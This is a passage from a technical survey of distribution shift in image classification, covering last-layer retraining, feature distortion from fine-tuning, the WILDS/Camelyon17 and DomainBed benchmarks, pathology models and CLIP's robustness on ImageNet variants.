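A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two features. The bird feature $b$ is $+1$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-1$ otherwise. It matches the true label in 90% of pictures, because some birds are hard to make out. The background feature $g$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and matches the label in 95% of source pictures and 50% of target pictures. The two classes are equally common, and the features make their mistakes independently. The last layer computes

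$$w_b\,b + w_g\,g$$

and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. When the two features disagree, the one with the larger weight decides.

| Weights | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| $w_b=2.2,\; w_g=2.9$ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| $w_b=2.2,\; w_g=0$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training gives the weights in the upper row, because the log loss is lowest when each weight is the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right. That is $\ln(0.90/0.10)=2.2$ for the bird and $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.9$ for the background. In a balanced set the background is right half the time, so retraining the last layer on that set changes the background's weight to $\ln 1=0$ and gives the lower row.

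Source accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the weights that fail on the target do better on the source. Alignment would not help either. As in the two-variable example of Johansson and colleagues, each feature is perfectly aligned on its own, and the background feature gives the lower source loss, so training would discard the bird feature.

Real features take many values instead of two, so the actual network still gets most pictures in the worst group right. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that Waterbirds networks do add up evidence in roughly this way, with the score for a picture close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone.

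### Testing the features separately from the classifier

Group DRO might improve the features, or it might only weight the same features better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by giving every network a new last layer trained on balanced data. On the worst group of Waterbirds, this raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. On six datasets of images and text, no special training method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2% over ordinary training once both had a new last layer.

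Waterbirds contains a few examples of every group in training. In a harder setting, the network sees nothing from the target domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) studied this in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, using benchmarks such as Office-Home. They held out one domain at a time and compared three procedures:

- Train the whole network on the other domains only.
- Train it on the other domains, freeze the features, and retrain the last layer with labelled pictures from every domain, including the new one.
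- Train the whole network on every domain.

They call any use of labels from the new domain "cheating", and they test on different pictures from those they train on. Retraining the last layer with such labels beat the best results without them by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to training the whole network on every domain and sometimes did better, but it fell about 5 points short on a few domains.

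A linear classifier with enough features can fit almost anything, so Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the last-layer retraining on a network trained on ImageNet but on none of the benchmark's domains. This network did much worse, so training on the source domains had taught the original network features that also worked in a domain it had never seen. The advantage shrank when they greatly reduced the number of features, so part of it depends on having many features.

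They then tried to find a better last layer without any data from the new domain. Their method recentres and rescales each training domain's features so that they all have the same average and spread, then trains one linear classifier on them. For the new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. On Office-Home this gained about 3 points in each style over ordinary training of the last layer, but on one domain of another benchmark it lost 3.6 points. The method recovered only a small part of the gain that labels from the new domain had made possible.

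### How fine-tuning distorts features

Training on the source can also harm features that were initially good. In Yosinski's experiment, fine-tuning the copied layers raised accuracy, but the test images came from the same distribution as the labelled training images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) also tested on other distributions in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their explanation of the harm works in a network with a single feature.

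Suppose pretraining has produced the feature $z=3x_1+3x_2$, and the correct answer is $20x_1+20x_2$. A last-layer weight of $20/3$ is then right for every input. In the labelled source data, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. In the target, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. A linear probe finds $20/3$ from the source data and is right on the target too. Fine-tuning goes differently:

1. The last-layer weight $v$ starts at 0, so the network answers 0 and the source error is large.
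2. Training reduces this error by raising both $v$ and the feature's coefficient for $x_1$, call it $b_1$. The coefficient for $x_2$ stays at 3, because $x_2$ is 0 in every training example and the coefficient has no effect on the error.
3. Each small step changes $v$ in proportion to $b_1$, and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$. Their squares therefore grow by the same amount, and $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at its starting value of 9.
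4. Training ends when $v\,b_1=20$, which gives $v=4$ and $b_1=5$.
5. The source answer is now exactly right. The target answer is $4\times3=12$ instead of 20.

Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises steadily to 4 and the target answer never exceeds 12. A new last layer cannot fit both domains either, because source inputs now need a weight of 4 and target inputs still need $20/3$. Before fine-tuning, a single weight fit both domains, so fine-tuning has raised the joint error above zero.

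The remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. If $v$ starts at $20/3$, the source error is already 0, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, fine-tuning still changes the weights, but much less. Long and colleagues used a partial version of this idea in DAN, where the new last layer starts at random but learns ten times as fast as the other layers. In the example, that would bring the target answer to 17.1. Kumar and colleagues report that on Living-17, the animal photograph dataset, training the last layer first worked better than giving it a higher learning rate.

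"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves the general result for two-layer linear networks whose training data do not cover every direction of the input space. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the linear probe's target error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. The paper also tests deep networks on ten shifts, including DomainNet, Living-17 and satellite images from other continents.

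| Training | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, other distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest gap was on DomainNet, with training on sketches and testing on other styles. Fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy there, while training only the last layer reached 79.7%. Fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifts, both with test sets that closely imitate the training data. It also did better on Living-17, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network. These exceptions fit the theory, which assumes good features and a large shift.

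They checked the mechanism by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 pictures. Features moved by 0.0188 on average for pictures like the training data and by 0.0167 for pictures from the other distribution. The first group moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the theory some features do not move at all. Stronger evidence comes from training the last layer first, which cut both movements to about a twentieth and gave the highest accuracy.

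Rosenfeld and colleagues found that source training improved the features for a new domain, while Kumar and colleagues found that it made predictions there worse. Rosenfeld's team retrained the last layer on labels from the new domain, so it could use whatever the features contained, but Kumar's team trained it only on source labels. A network may gain useful information about a new domain and still have a last layer that uses it badly.

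### What the retraining data must contain

The repair in Waterbirds depended on a set of labelled pictures with equal groups, which can't be built without knowing the groups. Several later studies reported gains without group labels, even from held-out data that seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

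Their first explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point. The large groups would then determine where that point lies, and fresh data, whose features have not collapsed, would correct the resulting bias. But the networks' features did not collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, removing examples until the small groups were between 5% and 100% of the size of the large ones while keeping the total amounts fixed. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A retrained layer also did about as well as a whole network trained on data of the same balance. On Waterbirds and the toxic comments, the correlation between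 the two methods' results was above 0.9.

Hill and colleagues conclude that the methods without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly. One gives more weight to held-out examples that are difficult for the first network, and these tend to come from the small groups. Another improved on Waterbirds because it used the official validation set, where each type of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds. A new last layer therefore helps little when the learner has only data like the source.

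Besides balanced labels, we can use pairs of pictures, for instance the same bird against two backgrounds, as Bai, Currie and colleagues do in *GRIT*. They compute the features of both pictures with a fixed pretrained network and take the difference, which should contain little besides the background. From many such differences they estimate the main directions in which the features vary, remove those directions, and train the last layer on what remains. In the example with features $b$ and $g$, this would remove $g$ and leave the classifier with the bird.

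On a variant of Waterbirds and on coloured digits, removing these directions improved average accuracy under shift for all eight training objectives that Bai and colleagues tried, including Group DRO. The pairs have to cover every kind of variation that the classifier should ignore. On pictures of cars with two misleading cues, the background and a second object, pairs for both cues gave higher worst-group accuracy than pairs for either one. If the pairs also differ in relevant ways, the method can discard useful information. The method thus needs no labels from the target, but someone has to specify what the classifier should ignore.

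### Features that never form

A new last layer cannot recover information that the features lack. Several theoretical papers suggest that an easy shortcut can keep a network from learning the harder feature at all. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network learns the misleading feature rapidly under ordinary training, while the weights for the real one barely change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves in a simplified model that a network learns a shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut is strong and reliable enough.

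*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the label depends on whether two of the $d$ inputs agree, so neither input is informative by itself. A two-layer network can normally learn this from only slightly more than $d$ examples, but that is no longer enough when a simple shortcut is also present.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the same effect in deeper networks trained from random weights. In their Dominoes datasets, the top half of each picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, training a new last layer brought worst-group accuracy almost to that of a network trained without the shortcut, so the original network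 had learned the harder feature despite the shortcut.

When the shortcut was always right, the original networks scored 0% in the worst group. With a new last layer, accuracy was high for the digits and the clothes but still not for the cars and trucks. Even the high accuracy on clothes is little evidence of what the network had learned, because a network trained only on the top halves, which never showed clothes, reached 92.1% on them with a new last layer, about the same as the network trained on whole pictures. On cars and trucks it reached 61.4%, again about the same. Training on whole pictures clearly helped only for the digits, with 99% against about 92%.

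Retraining the last layer only partly corrects an ImageNet network's reliance on texture. When a picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet goes by the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures, while a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. The ImageNet features therefore contain some information about shape that the original last layer did not use, but far less than features trained on the altered pictures.

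The quality of the features also depends heavily on pretraining. With a stronger pretrained network, Izmailov and colleagues used ordinary training and a new last layer to reach a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on the celebrity faces. The same method set a record on satellite pictures of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, but its accuracy was only 50% in the region of the world where it did worst. Either the features or the pictures lacked information that a new last layer could not supply.

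## Tissue slides from a new hospital

The satellite pictures belong to *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built around shifts that occur in practice. For example, the animal photographs come from newly installed cameras and the product reviews from new customers. Koh's team kept only datasets on which ordinary training lost a lot of accuracy, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common such losses are. They left out a shift between product categories in Amazon reviews because it did little harm. They also left out records of police stops in New York, where predictions were much worse for some groups and places. Training on those groups alone did not help, so the cause was probably noisier data rather than the shift.

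### Five hospitals

One of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, with ten annotated slides from each. The task is to decide whether the centre of a small patch contains tumour. Laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible, and the shade varies between laboratories. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that staining was the main difference between these hospitals. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that the scanners also differed, with three hospitals using the same one and the other two each using a different one.

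Koh's team trained a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on patches from three hospitals. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. Half the patches in every set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

| Patches | Slides | Number of patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds |
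|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, for training | 30 | 302,436 | – | – |
| Training hospitals, held out | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital, for choosing settings | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital, for the final test | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 |

The error rate is more than four times as high in the test hospital as in the training hospitals. The 93.2% is somewhat inflated because the held-out patches come from slides that the network trained on. The 70.3% is probably lower than the accuracy in a typical new hospital, because the researchers tested on the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a newly trained copy of this network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two hospitals.

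To check whether the test hospital's patches are harder to classify, Koh's team moved one of the hospital's ten slides, about 6% of its patches, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the accuracy gap comes from the shift.

With a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, two runs of the same program can easily differ by ten points in the test hospital, and their results in the other four hospitals do not reliably show which run will do better there. Koh's team also trained networks with CORAL, an alignment method, to match the averages and covariances of features across the three training hospitals. In the fourth hospital, CORAL's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training, but in the fifth it was 59.5%, compared with 70.3%.

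### Choosing settings without target labels

Every alignment method has settings to choose, such as the weight of the penalty. The usual way is to try several and keep the one that does best on held-out labelled data from the distribution on which the model will be used. For a new domain, no such data exist. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examines the consequences and introduces DomainBed, a testbed for domain generalization, where a learner has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target.

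They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. For each method and each target domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them in three ways:

- Use held-out pictures from the source domains. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave out each source domain in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. This assumes that the target differs from the sources about as much as they differ from each other.
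- Use labelled pictures from the target. This is cheating, but it indicates how much better choices could achieve.

They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average target accuracy over the seven datasets for ordinary training and three alignment methods.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | CORAL | MMD penalty | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
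| Held-out source pictures | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Each source domain in turn | 63.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Labelled target pictures | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. A later comparison, extended to fourteen algorithms, had the same result. How the settings were chosen mattered more than which method was used, since DANN's average varied by seven points depending on that choice.

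Results on coloured digits show how this can mislead. With settings chosen on source pictures, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on target labels, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. A researcher who tuned the new method on the target and the baseline on the source would report a gain of about 18 points. Tuning both on the source gives no gain, and tuning both on the target gives a gain of about 12 points that nobody could obtain in practice.

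Weak baselines also inflated earlier gains. In DomainBed, ordinary training beat the best published result on each of four common benchmarks, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger image alterations and careful tuning. They add that some specialised methods might overtake ordinary training again if given the same improvements.

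In DomainBed, held-out source pictures worked best for choosing a model among the methods that don't use the test domain, while Koh and colleagues found that a separate labelled domain did as well or better in WILDS. They suggest the results differ because WILDS has many similar domains, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. Yu (2024) argues in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that even DomainBed's protocol may leak information about the test domain. Theory does not settle the choice either, since Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* that the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not tightly explain how well ordinarily trained networks do on new domains.

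### Unlabelled data from the test hospital

The methods in DomainBed had no target data, which is a harder setting than the one in the 2015 claim. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, including 600,030 patches from Camelyon17's test hospital. They then gave three families of methods the same labelled and unlabelled data:

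- **Alignment:** CORAL and DANN.
- **Self-training:** three forms of pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update the provisional labels continually, while Noisy Student first trains a teacher network to the end and then a student on the teacher's labels.
- **Self-supervised pretraining:** SwAV for images, and for text the prediction of hidden words. The network then fine-tunes on the labelled source data.

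They tuned every method on a labelled validation set from a different distribution than the test set. The table gives the score on the target for ordinary training and for the best method of each family. A dash means they tested no method of that family.

| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Alignment | Self-training | Self-supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
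| Satellite pictures, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animal photographs, average F1 score over species | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellite pictures, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs, accuracy | 50.5 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | 65.7 |
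| Amazon reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues tried alignment on six datasets, and it did not beat ordinary training on any of them. Self-training with Noisy Student gained 4.7 points on Camelyon17 and 3.0 on the satellite pictures. Self-training also gained 0.3 points on toxic comments, but that is well within the variation between runs. SwAV gained 9.4 points on Camelyon17 and 1.5 on the satellite pictures, and it reduced the spread between seeds on Camelyon17 from 7.4 points to 2.0. Everywhere else, the unlabelled data did not help. Programming errors are unlikely to explain these failures, because all the methods except CORAL beat ordinary training when tested on a transfer from photographs to sketches in DomainNet.

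The other methods had room to improve. On the satellite images, ordinary training with true labels for the extra data reached 58.7%, about 21 points above Noisy Student.

On Camelyon17, ordinary training now scores 82.0% instead of about 70% because all the image classifiers were trained on altered pictures. The alterations include random colour changes that imitate differences in staining. This simple step added 11.2 points without any data from the test hospital, more than SwAV added on top of it.

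DANN scored 68.4% there, 13.6 points below ordinary training. A difference in class proportions may explain part of this failure. The labelled patches are half tumour by design, but unlabelled patches can't be balanced this way, and tumour usually takes up a small part of a slide. If 20% of the unlabelled patches contained tumour and the features were perfectly aligned, the source and target risks would add up to at least 0.30.

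The SwAV networks misclassified 7.7% of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 8.6% from the test hospital. A single DenseNet can therefore classify patches from both accurately, and the joint error λ for this class of networks is at most about 0.16, the sum of the two error rates. Ordinary training on unaltered patches gave a combined error of 0.43, so training with source labels alone did not find these better networks.

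### Which groups the alterations connect

The clock-and-butterfly example of Shen and colleagues also applies to tissue, and suggests why SwAV helps even though its features still reveal which hospital a patch came from. There are four groups of patches: tumour and normal tissue from hospital A, which has labels, and tumour and normal tissue from hospital B, which doesn't. An alteration such as a crop or colour change can make a patch look as if it came from another group. Two sets of made-up probabilities illustrate the argument.

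| After the alteration, the patch resembles | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| its own group | 60% | 60% |
| the same tissue from the other hospital | 20% | 5% |
| the other tissue from the same hospital | 15% | 25% |
| the other tissue from the other hospital | 5% | 10% |

Contrastive training favours features that alterations rarely change. Three features can distinguish the four groups. Each feature's agreement is the probability that an alteration preserves its value minus the probability that the alteration flips it. The tissue feature in case 1 has an agreement of $(0.60+0.20)-(0.15+0.05)=0.60$.

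| Feature | Tumour, A | Normal, A | Tumour, B | Normal, B | Agreement, case 1 | Agreement, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hospital | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mixed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Suppose the network has room for only two features and keeps the two with the highest agreement. In case 1 it keeps tissue and hospital. The hospital feature is constant within hospital A, so a classifier trained there relies on the tissue feature and gets every patch from hospital B right. In case 2 the network keeps hospital and mixed. The mixed feature matches the tissue in hospital A and is its exact opposite in hospital B, so a classifier trained on hospital A gets every patch from hospital B wrong.

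As with the clocks and butterflies, the domain is perfectly recognisable in both cases. The tissue feature's agreement minus the mixed feature's is twice the difference between the probability that an alteration changes only the hospital and the probability that it changes both hospital and tissue. This gives $2\times(0.20-0.05)=0.30$ in case 1 and $2\times(0.05-0.10)=-0.10$ in case 2, so the mixed feature has the higher agreement in case 2.

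An alignment penalty would remove the hospital feature but, as in the two-variable example of Johansson and colleagues, would not favor the tissue feature over the mixed one. In a related result, Shen and colleagues construct a case where contrastive pre-training provably leads to no target errors, while ordinary training and DANN can each reach the optimum of their own objective and still misclassify a third of the target.

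To see which case real pictures resemble, they trained a classifier to tell two groups of pictures apart and used its error to estimate how strongly alterations connect the groups. A higher error meant a stronger connection. On Living-17, the error was 36.6% for the same animal in different domains and 19.6% when both animal and domain differed. On DomainNet the gap was much smaller, 27.4% against 25.1%. A formula based on ratios of these estimates explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy across twelve DomainNet transfers. This is modest evidence, since the formula fits two parameters to only twelve points.

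An experiment on Living-17 is more convincing. Pretraining only on the pictures whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removes the pictures that connect the domains, gave target accuracy 4 to 16 points lower than pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Contrastive pretraining also beat DANN on two benchmarks where the connections were not measured, by 4.5 points on Entity-30 and by 20.2 points from STL-10 to CIFAR-10.

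Camelyon17 probably resembles case 1, because changing a patch's colours can imitate another hospital's stain without altering the tissue. No such simple change turns one country's landscape into another's, which may be why SwAV did not help to predict wealth. Measuring the connections requires class labels from the target, so a hospital without labels cannot check the condition beforehand.

### Large pathology models

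The Camelyon17 networks started from random weights. Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images, but the problem remains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that these models' features still mix information about the tissue with information about the scanner and stain. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* found losses under shift that extended to predicting gene mutations and survival from whole slides. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight foundation models on all twenty ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals and found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, depended mostly on the target hospital.

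Alignment can help these models. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) adapted two of them, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, to distinguish two types of lung cancer and, separately, two types of kidney cancer. They used a local version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the source patches of a class with the target patches that the current classifier assigns to that class. They trained a new last layer and small weight matrices added to the upper half of each model, using 300 patches per hospital. The table gives accuracy in the target hospital, averaged over the two classes and over 30 pairs of hospitals for lung cancer and 6 for kidney cancer.

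| Model and cancer | Last layer only | With alignment | Gain | Gain with target classes split 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, lung | 78.8% | 84.9% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| UNI, kidney | 93.3% | 96.5% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| CONCH-v1.5, lung | 76.2% | 84.3% | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| CONCH-v1.5, kidney | 86.0% | 96.9% | 10.8 | 6.2 |

Accuracy rose for 93% of the pairs. The gains in the first column are overstated because the method was tested on the same unlabelled patches it had adapted to. On fresh patches, the gains were 2.8 to 9.8 points. The method gained less when the class proportions differed, even though it aligns class by class, perhaps because its predictions of the target classes are then less reliable.

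It is not clear how much of the gain comes from alignment, because Vardi and colleagues do not report fine-tuning on the source labels without the penalty. They compare their method with a last layer on the original features and with standardising the stain colours, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. When they froze UNI and trained only a small network on its features with the same penalty, lung accuracy was 83.9%, so most of the gain did not require changing the foundation model.

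Making the hospital harder to recognise does not by itself raise accuracy. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) trained an adversarial module that removed hospital information from such features, and accuracy in recognising disease largely stayed the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead applies contrastive training to matched slides of the same tissue acquired in several ways, and reports gains in both robustness and later tasks. In terms of the four groups, a matched pair directly connects the same tissue across hospitals, so the method depends less on how well colour changes imitate the difference between hospitals.

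On ordinary photographs and drawings, alignment has less room to improve a strong pretrained model. On PACS, a DomainBed dataset with four picture styles, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 reached 85.7% accuracy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a plain linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that when a linear probe already does well, other specialised methods often only match it or do worse, although the paper's own method kept a clear lead.

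*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines contrastive training with alignment. Its advantage is largest when the network starts from random weights, and a pretrained vision transformer scores higher in the comparisons with a single source domain. Alignment can also make results worse. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), CLIP fine-tuned with DANN did worse on new domains than CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified method did better by making the encoder more aware of the domain and training only the final decision to be independent of it.

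## CLIP and the variants of ImageNet

CLIP's features did very well on the four picture styles of PACS, but the model became known for its robustness through a different test. Researchers choose two models that are equally accurate on ImageNet and compare them on other collections of pictures from the same classes. Five such collections are in common use:

- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, which its makers gathered by repeating the original procedure.
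- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 of the classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A has photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 got wrong.

The variants of ImageNet keep the same classes but change the pictures, so the shift is a change of domain. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest case. People do about equally well on it and on the original test set, yet most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy.

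### Accuracy beyond the trend

Suppose one model falls from 80% on ImageNet to 75% on a shifted test set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. To separate robustness to the shift from ImageNet accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimate how well a model with a given ImageNet accuracy normally does on the shifted set.

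They tested 204 models. For the 78 that had ordinary ImageNet training, they converted each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and fitted a straight line from ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy. On ImageNet-V2 the fit was almost perfect. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for ImageNet accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

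$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

For example, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues trained a CLIP model that classifies 68.3% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. The trend predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model at that level, but this one reached 44.8%, so its effective robustness on sketches is about 31 points.

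A high $\rho$ does not by itself make a model useful, because a change in training can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a change raises accuracy on the shifted test set.

Before CLIP, almost nothing raised either number on new photographs. Of the 204 models, 86 were built to be robust, for instance by training on altered or adversarial pictures, but most of these stayed on the line. Only much larger and more varied training sets helped on several shifts, and the gains were small. The best network of this kind, which learned from 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had no effective robustness. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, lowered accuracy but left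 the models on the same line.

### CLIP against an ordinary network

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. During training, it learns to match each picture with its text from among 32,768 candidates. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. For classification, the text network turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into a list of weights. These lists form a linear last layer on the image features. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the classifier needs no labelled examples.

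The table compares the largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The last column shows the same CLIP features with a new final layer that Radford and colleagues fitted to ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
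| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

The zero-shot model's lead ranges from 6 points on the new photographs to 74 on the hard ones in ImageNet-A. The 74 points exaggerate the difference because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a network of the same family with similar accuracy was bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that above its accuracy every extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points there. ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, has only 200 classes to choose from, so CLIP's higher accuracy on it than on ImageNet doesn't mean that paintings are easier for CLIP to classify than photographs. Neither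 problem affects the leads on sketches and ObjectNet, which are still 35 and 40 points.

Later models that learned from pictures and text went further. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels, and an average of 84.3% on the five variants. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a five-variant average of 76% for a mid-sized CLIP model trained on DataComp, a public collection of web images. The strongest of these models lose little accuracy on average on the variants, which lower the accuracy of ImageNet networks by tens of points.

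### Captions or a wider range of pictures

CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested five of them: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. It ruled out the number of images by citing the earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet.

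To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) needed the same pictures with and without text. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training pictures. They trained a small CLIP model on these pictures with their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures with their class labels. When accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the small model OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

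They then kept the varied photographs but removed most of the language. They took 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, which were also part of CLIP's training data, and trained an image network on the photographs alone. Then they fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on the Flickr collection | ImageNet | Average under shift |
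|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all pictures and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then a classifier | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models were more robust than the ImageNet trend predicts, by similar amounts. Varying the text prompts in more than a hundred ways changed effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing would. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness.

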